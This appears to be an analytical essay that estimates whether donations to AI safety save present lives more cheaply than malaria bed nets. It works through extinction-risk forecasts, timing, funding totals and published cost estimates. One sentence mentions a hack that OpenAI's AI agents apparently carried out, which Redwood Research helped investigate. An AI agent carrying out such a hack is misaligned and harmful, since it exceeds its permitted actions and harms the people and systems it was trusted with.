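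**320 billion × (1 − t/80)²**

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, spread evenly over the next ten years. On average, 7.5 billion of the people alive today would still be living when it happened, and they would lose about 282 billion life-years. Multiplying by 10% gives an expected loss of 750 million lives and 28 billion life-years.

If the same 10% risk is spread evenly over a century, an average of 3.2 billion of the people now alive would still be living when the catastrophe happened. None would be alive in the last 20 years of the century. The expected loss is 320 million deaths and 8.5 billion life-years. If the risk falls within ten years instead, the expected loss among people now alive is 2.3 times as many deaths and 3.3 times as many life-years.

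The straight line simplifies by putting deaths among people alive today at 100 million a year. The actual figure is now about 62 million and will rise as today's children grow old. A realistic curve with the same 40-year average would probably widen the gap slightly, because more of the people alive today would still be alive during the first ten years. The calculation also assumes that lifespans don't change.

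If health programmes save a life for $5,000, AI safety spending breaks even with them when each $1 billion reduces the probability of catastrophe by about 0.27 basis points in the ten-year case, or 0.63 in the century case. The adjustment for people now alive who would die before the catastrophe is much smaller if we also count people born in the meantime.

Applied to the 2026 panel, the correction reduces the experts' estimate considerably. Of their 5% risk by 2100, 0.3 points fall before the end of 2030, 1.7 points between then and 2050, and 3 points after 2050. On the straight-line assumption, about 7.8 billion, 6.6 billion and 3.1 billion of today's people would be alive at the midpoints of those periods. If every such disaster killed everyone, the expected number of present deaths would be

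**0.3% × 7.8 + 1.7% × 6.6 + 3% × 3.1 ≈ 0.23 billion**

Ignoring timing would give 0.4 billion expected deaths. But the panel's question covers any disaster that kills at least 10% of people. If each disaster killed only 10%, the expected number of deaths would be 23 million. In the cost formula, the panel's answer therefore corresponds to a p between about 0.3% and 2.9%, depending on how deadly the disasters are.

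A donor who fears AGI in particular also needs to know when it will arrive. If the danger begins around the superforecasters' median year of 2047, about a quarter of the people now alive will have died by then, and nearly half of the life-years at stake will have passed. If it begins within Hubinger's ten-year period, most of those life-years will remain. Two people who agree that the total risk is 10% can therefore differ by a factor of two or three on how much people now alive stand to lose.

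### Disasters that kill millions

AI safety work may also prevent disasters short of extinction, and an estimate based only on extinction leaves out the lives this would save. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, or about 30 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, before any adjustment for timing. Their figures imply another 1.7% chance of an AI disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity without causing extinction. If such disasters killed only a tenth, they would add 14 million expected deaths. If they killed half on average, they would add about 70 million, more than twice the number from extinction.

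Disasters that kill about a million people add far fewer expected deaths than extinction, even if they are far more likely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if current practices continue. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss above $100 billion, which might kill nobody. A 10% chance of a million deaths is 100,000 expected deaths, compared with 80 million for a 1% chance of extinction.

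The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-caused event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or failures in critical infrastructure. Such an event would directly add almost nothing to expected deaths. It might also lower the risk of a worse disaster, since some forecasters thought it would push governments to impose protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

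Whether AI safety money would prevent these disasters depends on what it pays for. Panel members mentioned engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and nuclear escalation as well as AI that turns against people. One of them wrote that mass deaths would probably involve human decisions, with AI in a supporting role. Research that makes an AI follow its user's instructions does little to stop a user who wants to build a pathogen. Safeguards that stop AI from helping with dangerous biology could prevent both a plague that kills ten million and one that kills nearly everyone. So a donor can't credit every AI safety grant with preventing all the deaths from smaller disasters.

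### How far the estimates can be trusted

The answers depend heavily on how surveys ask for them. When the institute surveyed the general public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in a version that asked for percentages and 1 in 15 million in one that asked for odds and gave different examples. Experts may be less easily swayed, but the AI Impacts survey suggests that wording matters for them too. The experts gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know exactly why the two dates are 56 years apart. If the danger depends on the later date, a gap that large could remove most of the value that preventing a catastrophe has for people alive now.

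The estimates also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* collected answers to a similar question from the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, and the median was about 50% before the discussion started. People who come to such events are obviously more worried than most. It is less clear how much similar selection affects the AI Impacts survey, which had a 10% response rate, or the 2022 tournament, where half of the experts dropped out but only a fifth of the superforecasters did.

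Even a good forecasting record is little evidence of accuracy on this kind of question. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof, which is difficult for a forecast of 10% that doesn't specify how the disaster would happen.

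*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI language models AI Impacts' question and got a median answer of 10%. That is twice the researchers' median from 2023 and equal to their median from December 2024. The models were trained on text that includes published human estimates, so their answers add very little evidence.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that its authors reposted in 2026, argues that none of these probabilities comes from a validated model and that stating them as numbers makes guesses look rigorous. It also argues that governments must justify restrictions to citizens who reject the guess. A private donor doesn't have to do that, but has the same lack of evidence. In The Irish Times, the philosopher Carissa Véliz says the predictions vary so much because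 "we are clueless", though she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

But being clueless about the risk doesn't make it small. A donor needs some reason to be confident that AI won't kill large numbers of people before treating p as zero, and the institute's sceptics were not that confident. If their 0.12% is read as the chance that everyone now alive dies, $1 billion of AI safety spending would have to remove about one part in 48 of the danger to match the same amount spent on health programmes at $5,000 a life. At Hubinger's 10%, it would have to remove one part in 4,000.

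## How much risk does an extra dollar for AI safety remove?

The least certain number in the comparison is r, the fraction of the risk that money removes, because no trial can measure it. The high end of GiveWell's range for the Nigerian malaria death rate is three times the low end, but guesses about r differ by far more.

Donors can check only the early steps between a grant and a reduction in risk. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes the results of ten years of its grants. The grants supported Cybench, a set of hacking tests that evaluators run on new AI models before release, and MATS, a training programme that reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. Like a count of bednets delivered, these results show what the money produced but not how much harm it prevented.

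### Guessing the effect of a whole budget

The simplest method is to ask an informed person how much a bigger budget would reduce the risk. Wiblin gave such an estimate in an early profile for 80,000 Hours, when the field had about $10 million a year. He put the chance of a serious AI catastrophe within a century at 1–10% and guessed that doubling the effort would reduce that risk by around 1%. Another 80,000 Hours estimate, also several years old, is that an extra $100 million a year would remove 1% of the risk.

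The second estimate leaves out how long the spending has to last, and whether the 1% is relative or absolute. Suppose the risk is 10%, the spending lasts 30 years and the reduction is relative. Then $3 billion removes 0.1 percentage points:

**10 basis points / $3 billion ≈ 3.3 basis points per $1 billion**

That is 13 times the break-even of 0.25 basis points. The estimate falls to 1 basis point if the spending has to last a century, and rises to 33 basis points if the reduction is a whole percentage point over 30 years. It can therefore vary by a factor of 33 even if the 1% is accepted.

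Little supports the 1% figure. In Wiblin's profile, it is a note beside a solvability score of 4 out of 8, part of a rubric for ranking causes. It also refers to catastrophes, which may leave many people alive. If catastrophes kill 28% of people on average, as in the earlier example, the 3.3 basis point reduction in their risk saves as many present lives as a 0.9 basis point reduction in extinction risk.

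### Multiplying a chain of probabilities

Another method breaks the problem into steps. One donor, who gives to the Against Malaria Foundation but works partly on AI safety, started with a 6% chance that AI kills everyone. He then assumed that some set of measures could remove a tenth of that risk, that people have a 10% chance of identifying those measures, and that they have a 10% chance of carrying them out successfully. The expected number of lives saved is

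**8 billion × 6% × 10% × 10% × 10% = 480,000**

If health programmes save a life for $4,000, they could save 480,000 lives, the same number as the AI plan, for $1.92 billion. The AI plan is the better choice if it costs less than that.

But the chain gives only the most a donor should be willing to pay for the plan. Someone still has to estimate what it would cost to find the right measures and put them into practice.

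Small changes in the guesses also change the answer a great deal. If each of the three 10% factors were 5%, the plan would save 60,000 lives and be worth $240 million. If each were 20%, it would save 3.84 million lives and be worth $15.4 billion, which is 64 times as much. It is hard to see how anyone could tell 5% from 20% for steps like these.

The donor himself thought 10% was too optimistic for the last two steps. Engineering ideas rarely work the first time, and companies have a huge financial incentive to keep making AI more capable. There may also be many possible worlds where the danger never arises or goes away without help, and many where it is already too late to act. Extra money makes a difference only in the remaining worlds. This objection applies to any way of estimating r.

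Critics replied that he was counting some difficulties twice. Having only one attempt makes success less likely, but it shouldn't also make people less likely to find a good idea. The chain also treats the plan as all or nothing, although a safety measure might work partially and a few governments could reduce the risk without worldwide agreement. Suppose the plan has a 10% chance of full success and a 30% chance of achieving half as much. It would then save, on average, 2.5 times as many lives as the chain implies.

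### Estimating the risk removed per researcher

A third set of estimates starts from people instead of money and uses a unit called the microdoom, a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, or 0.01 basis points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 people alive today in expectation. Saving the same number through health programmes would cost $40 million at $5,000 per life.

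The estimates assume that 350 people work on AI safety and that the risk from AI is above 20%. They give very different values for one person's career.

| Assumption | Microdooms averted per career |
|---|---|
| Growing from 350 people to 10,000 removes 10 percentage points of risk, with each person adding the same amount | 10 |
| Growing to about 100,000 people removes 20 percentage points, with each person adding less than the one before | 49 |
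| The 350 people already remove 10 percentage points, and a tenth of them have 90% of the impact | 31 for the median person, 286 on average |

The workforce has since grown. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* says that probably around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, research to make AI do what people intend and to keep it in check if it doesn't. Using that figure lowers the second estimate from 49 microdooms to about 17.

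To compare this with nets, a donor needs to know what a career costs. If a career lasts 30 years and costs $200,000 a year, it averts 17 microdooms for $6 million, or 29 basis points per $1 billion. That is more than a hundred times the break-even. If computing power and support staff bring the cost to $2 million a year, the figure falls to 2.9 basis points per $1 billion.

These numbers look impressive mainly because the model assumes that a big enough workforce would remove 20 percentage points of risk. At $200,000 per researcher per year, AI safety would beat nets even if 100,000 researchers could remove only 0.17 points. At $2 million, they would have to remove at least 1.7 points. Someone who doubts that research can reduce the risk much will reject the 20-point assumption, and nothing in the model supports it.

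It also leaves out what would have happened without the extra person. Someone else might have done the same research a year later, and most papers have little influence. If impact is as unequal as the last row of the table assumes, a donor who funds a typical researcher averts 31 microdooms, about a ninth of the average. To do better, the donor has to pick exceptional researchers in advance.

### Diminishing returns

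Even if past spending removed a lot of risk, the next dollar may remove much less. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, guesses that the first $1 billion spent on reducing existential risk does a great deal of good. He expects total spending over the next few decades to reach at least tens of billions of dollars, and thinks returns at that point will probably be 10 to 100 times lower.

Todd suggests that lowering existential risk by one percentage point might cost $10 billion at first, and the next point might cost $100 billion or more. If the risk is that everyone dies, the first point saves present lives at $125 each and the second at $1,250 or more. The first point is a reduction of 10 basis points per $1 billion. If that rate fell a hundredfold, it would be 0.1 basis points per $1 billion, which is below the break-even, and Todd accepts that someone who counts only present lives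 could easily prefer malaria nets.

Future spending matters to someone giving to AI safety today because another funder might have paid for the same project. If so, the gift frees that funder's money for something later and less promising. This effect, called funging, also applies to donations for bed nets.

One reply to Todd is that returns are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk. The value of the next dollar is then inversely proportional to the total already spent. Raising the total from $1 billion to $10 billion makes the next dollar a tenth as valuable, and raising it to $100 billion makes it a hundredth as valuable. Todd gave the same factors of 10 and 100, so this reply is mostly a more precise version of his view.

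A better objection is that the earliest work may not have been the easiest. AI safety began without an agreed method, so researchers could not start with the problems they knew how to solve. It is unclear whether the early efforts did more good than harm, apart from those that brought new people into the field. Coefficient Giving argues that donors have many more concrete opportunities now than they did recently, because newer AI models give researchers better tools and more qualified people want to work on safety. Those changes would counteract the decline in the next dollar's value as budgets grow.

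Uncertainty about how far returns have fallen also limits how pessimistic a donor should be. Suppose there is a 90% chance that returns have fallen a hundredfold and a 10% chance that they haven't fallen at all. The expected effect of the next dollar is then about 11% of what an early dollar achieved, a roughly ninefold fall.

### How much others are spending

AI safety funding has grown quickly. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a later 80,000 Hours profile, puts 2020 spending on reducing the worst risks from AI at around $50 million. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation alone committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

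The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform where donors can fund projects directly, gives figures for the other main philanthropic funders. Its total for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is higher because it includes a second fund.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
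| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |
| Total | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |

The totals are rough because some money appears twice when one funder passes it to another, and because the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November 2026. Most of the growth comes from established donors giving more. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had long been in the field.

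There seems to be no comparable total for companies and governments, only separate commitments. Manifund mentions computing power that the chipmaker Nvidia values at $250 million over five years, and a British research fund of over £27 million that includes money from AI companies and philanthropists. AI companies also pay their own safety researchers. If 500 researchers each cost $1 million a year, an invented figure, that would add $500 million a year.

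Estimates based on older spending totals can overstate what the next dollar does. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of 1,000), puts global spending in 2024 at just over $100 million, well below what Coefficient Giving says it alone committed. The chain of probabilities has a similar problem. Its $1.92 billion limit is about what philanthropists expect to give in 2026, so if the plan needed ten years of funding at that rate, it would cost nearly ten times the limit.

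We can use Wiblin's guess to see how much the growth in spending might matter. If each doubling of annual spending removes 1% of a 10% risk, it removes 10 basis points. Suppose other donors keep spending S billion dollars a year for 30 years, and someone adds a small amount to each year's total. The reduction per extra $1 billion is then

**10 / (ln 2 × 30 × S) ≈ 0.48 / S basis points**

where ln 2, about 0.69, converts the effect of a full doubling into the effect of a small increase.

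| Annual spending | Risk removed by an extra $1 billion |
|---|---|
| $10 million, when Wiblin wrote | 48 basis points |
| $50 million, in 2020 | 9.6 basis points |
| $570 million, in 2025 | 0.84 basis points |
| $1.85 billion, in 2026 | 0.26 basis points |

On this guess, an extra dollar for AI safety once removed almost 200 times as much risk as it needed to match health programmes, and now it only just matches them. Including $500 million from companies would lower the last figure to about 0.20. If the spending needs to last only ten years, all the figures triple. The exact numbers depend on an untested guess about doublings, but a 185-fold rise in spending is a reason to be wary of any cost-effectiveness estimate from the field's early years.

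Returns diminish in global health too. Like GiveWell, Coefficient Giving lowered its funding standard in 2026, from 2,000 to 1,000 times its benchmark, as *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports. At GiveWell's current minimum, the break-even is only 0.11 basis points, less than half of 0.26.

Some money from AI investments will pay for malaria nets. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving now donates its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. This keeps its policy grants independent of any financial interest in those companies.

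### What a small donor adds

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, says its main constraint is staff time rather than money. In a 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it says a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, the money usually sits in an account for another year. So a small gift to a project that Coefficient Giving was about to fund may only add to this unspent money.

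Even so, good organisations can be short of money. One commenter on the recruitment post named five organisations, including MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million. Coefficient Giving replied that an organisation may remain short of money because it wants to depend less on one funder, or because its extra plans may do some good but fall below the foundation's standard. It may also have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or be waiting for someone to review its request.

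The effect of a small gift depends on why the gap exists. If the organisation is waiting for a review, the gift lets it start work some months earlier. If its plans fell below the standard, the donor is paying for work that Coefficient Giving considers less valuable than its own next grant.

A gift can do more when an organisation wants a broader set of supporters. Coefficient Giving says many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from one source, so a dollar from someone else can let them accept about one more dollar from Coefficient Giving's main donor. It also says policy groups sometimes need funders who suit their politics or region, and that it can typically recommend grants to outside donors that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as its main donor's marginal AI safety funding. If that marginal funding removes 0.26 basis points of risk per $1 billion, the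 recommended grants would remove about 0.5 to 1.3 basis points per $1 billion.

That claim comes from an organisation trying to recruit donors who give at least $250,000 a year. It dates from October 2025, before the foundation's AI giving nearly tripled. Someone with $1,000 would have to find the neglected opportunities without the organisation's advice.

Many small projects go unfunded. In 2026, grantmaking.ai gave $1 million to 33 projects out of 581 applications, an average of about $30,000 each. Manifund reports that reviewers endorsed 91 of them, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. But larger organisations are also moving into small grants. BlueDot Impact, which began by offering AI safety courses, has made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,000, and it decides on requests to its rapid programme in five days on average.

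The timing of a gift may also matter. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, models what could happen if the OpenAI Foundation and the founders of Anthropic donate much of their wealth. In the main scenario, $6.84 billion becomes available for AI safety in 2028, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of it well and doesn't catch up until 2033. In that case, a gift made before 2028 could do more than the same gift made afterwards, especially if it trains people who can put the larger sums to use.

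The scenario depends on the value of private companies and on what their owners decide to do. Its starting figure of $0.41 billion of funding in 2027 is also too low, because Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than twice that in 2026. The field may therefore be able to use more money in 2028 than the model assumes. Still, Coefficient Giving expects more philanthropic money to arrive and argues that a dollar now helps organisations more than a dollar in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

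### Safety work that raises the risk

Some money given for AI safety may make a catastrophe more likely. The usual worry is that it speeds up AI development. Research that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to customers, and the extra revenue can pay for a more capable model. Training programmes could have a similar effect. Coefficient Giving lists as an achievement that alumni of MATS, one such programme, work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They may make these companies' models safer, but they may also help build powerful models sooner.

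Coefficient Giving once made a grant to OpenAI, and a commenter on the recruitment post says the grant "looks fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight". Safety donors now worry about OpenAI's models, among others. But it is hard to know how much the grant changed, since OpenAI had other backers and might have grown just as fast without it. Coefficient Giving has recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate a hack that OpenAI's AI agents carried out.

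Funders disagree about which grants do harm. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly supports work on existential risk from AI, invited nine people to join an advisory panel. According to Manifund, it sought their views on 30 to 35 proposed grants because there was disagreement over whether the good effects outweighed the bad. The fund recommended 115 grants in its main round that year. If experienced funders were unsure about that many proposals, a donor who assumes that every safety grant lowers the risk is probably too optimistic.

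A small change in the timing of an AI catastrophe can matter as much as a large donation to global health. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in 20 years. On the straight-line assumption used earlier, people now alive would lose 180 billion life-years if that happened, or 186 billion if it happened a year sooner. Bringing the catastrophe forward by a year would therefore increase their expected loss by about 600 million life-years, or 12 million for each week. That is roughly what $1 billion spent on bed nets would save, if it saved 200,000 people with an average of 59 years left.

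So if $1 billion of safety research made AI arrive a week earlier, it would do as much harm as the nets do good, leaving aside any benefits of faster AI. No one knows whether any safety grant has shifted the date by a week. By the same calculation, if $1 billion of grants to slow AI down, such as those for campaigns to limit the speed of development, delayed the danger by a week, they would help people now alive as much as the nets, even if the eventual risk stayed at 10%.

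## What do the published estimates say, and which assumptions drive them?

Published estimates of the cost of saving the life of someone alive now by reducing existential risk range from about $16 to more than $100,000. Few people have tried to make such an estimate. According to *Is there an AI safety GiveWell*, an online discussion, nobody can estimate the effect of a gift to an AI safety organisation with anything close to GiveWell's rigour. A rough estimate is possible, but the estimator has to invent the most uncertain inputs, and readers who prefer different inputs will get a radically different result.

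Most of the estimates use the same inputs as the cost formula, so we can compare them one input at a time.

### Two simple estimates, 350 times apart

The 2018 estimate by Lewis, in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, covers extinction from every cause, not only AI. He starts with 7.6 billion people whose average age is 38 and whose life expectancy is 70.5 years. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years in total. He puts the risk of extinction at 1% over the century, spread evenly, which is 1 in 10,000 each year. He then assumes that spending $1 billion in a year removes 1% of that year's risk, an assumption he borrows from work on biosecurity by Millett and Snyder-Beattie. One year's spending saves

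**247 billion × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 247,000 life-years**

at about $4,050 each. Lewis himself gives a slightly larger effect of about 330,000 life-years, which comes to $3,000 each. His headline result is nevertheless a mean of $9,200, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. Nets cost about $85 per life-year if they save a life for $5,000 and each person saved gains 59 years. So even the bottom of Lewis's range is about 18 times as expensive as nets.

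Lewis's average age looks too high. The United Nations' population estimates for 2019 put about 26% of people under 15, 16% between 15 and 24, 49% between 25 and 64, and 9% at 65 or over. Taking 7, 20, 43 and 73 as typical ages for those groups gives an average of about 33. Subtracting an average age from life expectancy at birth also undercounts the years people have left, because someone who has reached 65 will usually live well past 70. Using Bostrom's average of 40 remaining years avoids both problems and lowers Lewis's cost from $4,050 to about $3,300 per life-year, which doesn't change the ranking.

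The forecaster Eli Lifland made a much more favourable estimate in 2022. He took the 80,000 Hours figure that an extra $100 million a year would remove 1% of the risk from AI, assumed the spending would last 30 years, and used Ord's 10% for the risk:

**$3 billion / (8 billion × 1% × 10%) = $375 per life**

He compared this with $4,500 for GiveWell's programmes, which makes AI safety 12 times as cost-effective.

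In the same unit, Lewis's inputs give about $132,000 per life, 350 times Lifland's figure. The largest part of the gap comes from the spending each assumes is needed to remove 1% of the risk. Lifland assumes $3 billion in total, while Lewis assumes $1 billion a year for the whole century, or $100 billion, which is 33 times as much. Lifland also assumes a risk ten times as high. The small remainder comes from population growth between 2018 and 2022.

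Lewis's $1 billion is easy to misread as a single payment that removes 1% of the whole century's risk. That reading would give $1,300 per life instead of $132,000, and would rank AI safety above nets. A forum commenter in 2017 did assume a single payment. He or she supposed a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within 50 years and an extra $1 billion that removes 1% of that chance, which comes to $125 per life. The commenter was "probably not quite as optimistic as this" but still preferred AI safety to poverty reduction for helping the present generation.

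Lifland's conclusion was more cautious than his own numbers. Because the estimates were so fragile, he described existential risk work and global health as roughly equal in cost-effectiveness, meaning within a factor of 10 to 100. He argued that a strong preference for existential risk work may therefore require caring about future people. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy replied that the 80,000 Hours figure is too optimistic, given the projects that donors could actually fund.

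### Averaging uncertain costs

Lewis's mean of $9,200 is more than twice the figure his point values give, because he entered ranges for the uncertain inputs and the highest possible costs raise the average a lot.

Suppose $1 billion is equally likely to save a million life-years, at $1,000 each, or 100,000, at $10,000 each. The expected number saved is 550,000, so each expected life-year costs about $1,800. Averaging the two costs would instead give $5,500. A donor who wants to save as many life-years as possible in expectation should use the $1,800 figure.

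Lewis's figures of $9,200 and $4,050 per life-year are two summaries of the same guesses. The first is the mean he reports, and the second, which comes from his point values, is close to the cost per expected life-year. We can estimate both by assuming that his range covers the middle 90% of a lognormal distribution, the usual choice for a product of uncertain numbers. This gives a mean of about $9,100, a cost per expected life-year of about $4,300, and a median of about $6,200 per life-year.

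For a wider range, the choice of summary matters much more. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, mainly compare AI safety with preparing to produce food if smoke or ash blocked out the sun. They also estimate that AI safety saves present lives for $16 to $12,000 each. On the same lognormal assumption, that range has three quite different summaries:

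| Summary of the same range | Cost per life |
|---|---|
| Mean cost | $3,300 |
| Median cost | $440 |
| Cost per expected life saved | $58 |

AI safety looks slightly better than nets at $5,000 per life if we use the mean, and 86 times better if we use the last figure. The distribution also implies about an 11% chance that AI safety costs more than $5,000 per life, which would make nets the better choice.

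### What the $16 to $12,000 model assumes

Denkenberger and colleagues estimate what happens when one more researcher joins the field. Their inputs are ranges, and the averages are as follows.

| Step | Average |
|---|---|
| Existential risk from AI over the next 100 years | about 5.4% |
| Share of that risk removed by doubling all safety work | 3% |
| Researchers in the field when dangerous AI arrives | 500 |
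| Effect of the next researcher, relative to the average of 500 more | 1.4 |
| Researchers eventually gained for each one added now | 2.3 |
| Cost of a researcher's career | $6 million |
| Deaths in a catastrophe | 9 billion |

The 5.4% combines two methods. One multiplies the total existential risk, 16% on average, by AI's share of it, 26%. The other estimates the risk from AI directly, at 8%. The paper gives the first method twice the weight of the second because breaking the question into steps forces more thought.

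One added researcher then saves

**9 billion × 5.4% × 3% × 1.4 × 2.3 / 500 ≈ 94,000 lives**

For $6 million, that is $64 per life, close to the $58 above.

Several of these assumptions favour AI safety. The model counts 2.3 researchers towards a donor's impact but includes the cost of only one, which the paper itself calls arguably too generous. Including the cost of all 2.3 raises the figure to about $147 per life. The estimate also counts nine billion deaths, which is more than the number of people now alive, so it includes some people not yet born.

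The size of the field matters more. Five hundred researchers at $6 million each cost $3 billion over their careers, but philanthropic funders alone expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. If they gave that much every year for 30 years, the total would be about $55 billion. Returns in the model are logarithmic, so the cost of saving another life rises in proportion to the total, from $147 to about $2,700. If the risk is also spread evenly over the century, an average of only 3.2 billion of today's people would still be alive when a catastrophe struck, and the cost rises to about $7,600. Together, these changes put AI safety behind bed nets without assuming that the research is any less likely to work.

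The share removed by doubling is the weakest input. It ranges from 0.1% to 10% and comes from unpublished work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project and two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Denkenberger and colleagues used that work because they found no other credible public model of how AI safety research affects the long-term future.

The paper's published range of $16 to $12,000 per life may also be out of date. In its main results for AI safety, each dollar adds between 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 1 × 10⁻¹¹ of the value of humanity's future. If the chance of nine billion deaths falls by the same amount, the cost per life is between $11 and $5,600, and the upper figure is roughly half the published one. A companion paper by some of the same researchers, on preparing for a loss of electricity and industry, repeats the published range alongside an older and less favourable version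 of the model, so the two papers count as one estimate.

### A funding threshold is not a result

Lifland's table also gives $125 to $1,250 per life saved for existential risk work in general. He took this from a proposal for a fund that would aim to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points for every $100 million to $1 billion spent. A reduction of that size saves 800,000 of eight billion people in expectation, and dividing the spending by that number gives the range.

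A critic objected that the proposal states what donors should be willing to pay, but that nobody has shown they can buy the reduction at that price. Proposing that GiveWell fund only programmes that save a life for $500 would not be evidence that such programmes exist. The critic suspected that the threshold was based on estimates for particular projects, but wanted to see them. The choice of projects would matter because some would help survivors rebuild after a catastrophe, and those would save few of the eight billion people alive now.

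The person who proposed the threshold replied that it came from asking how to divide the money available for existential risk among its possible uses. Much of the judgement behind it came from an afternoon of fairly clear thinking and a few more days of less careful work. The proposer accepted a moderate penalty for projects that help survivors, but would still not be surprised if existential risk work saved present lives more cheaply than global health work. Donors chose today's health programmes from a limited set with strong evidence, while those who chose existential risk work had set aside almost all their aversion to uncertainty and strangeness.

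That is a reasonable argument for looking into existential risk work, but the evidence is still missing, so the critic's objection holds. The $125 to $1,250 should not count as an estimate of what a donation achieves.

A later figure for the last dollar that Open Philanthropy spends on existential risk is much less favourable. It is $200 trillion per "world saved", or a 0.05 basis point reduction in risk for $1 billion. Divided among eight billion people, that is $25,000 per life, 20 times the top of Lifland's range. If this is also a standard for choosing grants, it has the same weakness as the threshold, but it shows that a funder's standard can imply a cost well above that of nets.

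Lifland makes large adjustments by judgement in two of his other estimates. For biological risks, he cites a paper in which $250 billion removes 1% of the risk. If the risk is 3%, that comes to $104,000 per life saved. Lifland adopts $1,000 as a rough best guess instead, because the original figure is conservative, according to the paper, and because work on biological risks would also prevent smaller pandemics. If this work costs $104,000 per life saved, nets are about 20 times as cost-effective, but if it costs $1,000, they are only a fifth as cost-effective.

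For nuclear war, he assumes that $25 billion would remove 1% of a 40% chance of a war that kills five billion people, which gives $1,250 per life. He describes this as the same tractability as for biological risks, but the paper's figure for those is $250 billion, ten times as much. Using $250 billion would raise the cost to $12,500 per life, and nets would again be cheaper.

### Estimates made per researcher

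The most recent estimate comes from *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem 2026), written by a first-year university student choosing a career. He tried to keep every assumption modest, and estimated that an early-career safety researcher does as much good as donating $13.6 million to GiveWell's programmes. At the $4,000 per life he uses, that is equivalent to saving 3,400 lives over a career. The career lasts only 3.6 years because he assumes that AGI arrives around 2033 and ends it.

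This is not a present-only estimate, since he puts about 90 billion people at stake, most of them unborn. If we scale his result down to eight billion, the researcher saves about 300 lives. Multiplying the inputs he states gives about half as many:

**8 billion × 0.75% × 5% × (1.7 / 15,000) / ln 2 × 30% ≈ 150 lives**

Here 0.75% is the risk, 5% is the share of it removed by each doubling of cumulative research, and 1.7 out of 15,000 is the newcomer's share of all research years. The 30% allows for the chance that someone equally good would have taken the job. The article's inputs don't fully explain the difference between 150 and 300.

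If the researcher costs $200,000 a year, or $720,000 in all, saving the life of someone alive today costs $2,400 to $4,800, which is less than the $5,000 it costs with bed nets. If the researcher costs $1 million a year, which is plausible for someone who uses a lot of computing power, the cost per life rises to between $12,000 and $24,000.

The 0.75% was a mistake. Hazem had attributed it to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, but a member pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. With 25%, the cost falls by a factor of 33, to between $72 and $144 per life. Hazem had used an AI model to help find sources, and he now warns that other numbers are probably wrong too. He left the article unchanged and endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. On those assumptions, a donor who counts only present lives would be roughly indifferent between AI safety and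 nets. That is a much weaker conclusion than he reached by counting 90 billion people.

Counting future people changes other estimates far more. A comment on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* assumes that the Milky Way could hold 10³⁶ people over time, and concludes that a median safety researcher who averts 31 microdooms saves about 10³¹ lives. If only people now alive count, averting 31 microdooms saves 248,000 lives. At a career cost of $6 million, that is $24 per life.

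A commenter on *How would you estimate the value of delaying AGI by 1 day* values delaying AI rather than reducing its risk, and concludes that GiveWell's standards might justify spending $500 million to postpone misaligned AI by a day if it has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The commenter's intermediate figures don't produce that total, partly because the commenter assumes that GiveWell can buy a year of life for 50 cents. One extra day for eight billion people is 22 million life-years, and a tenth of that is 2.2 million. At $85 per life-year, the delay would be worth about $190 million to a donor, but someone would still have to estimate what it would cost to bring about.

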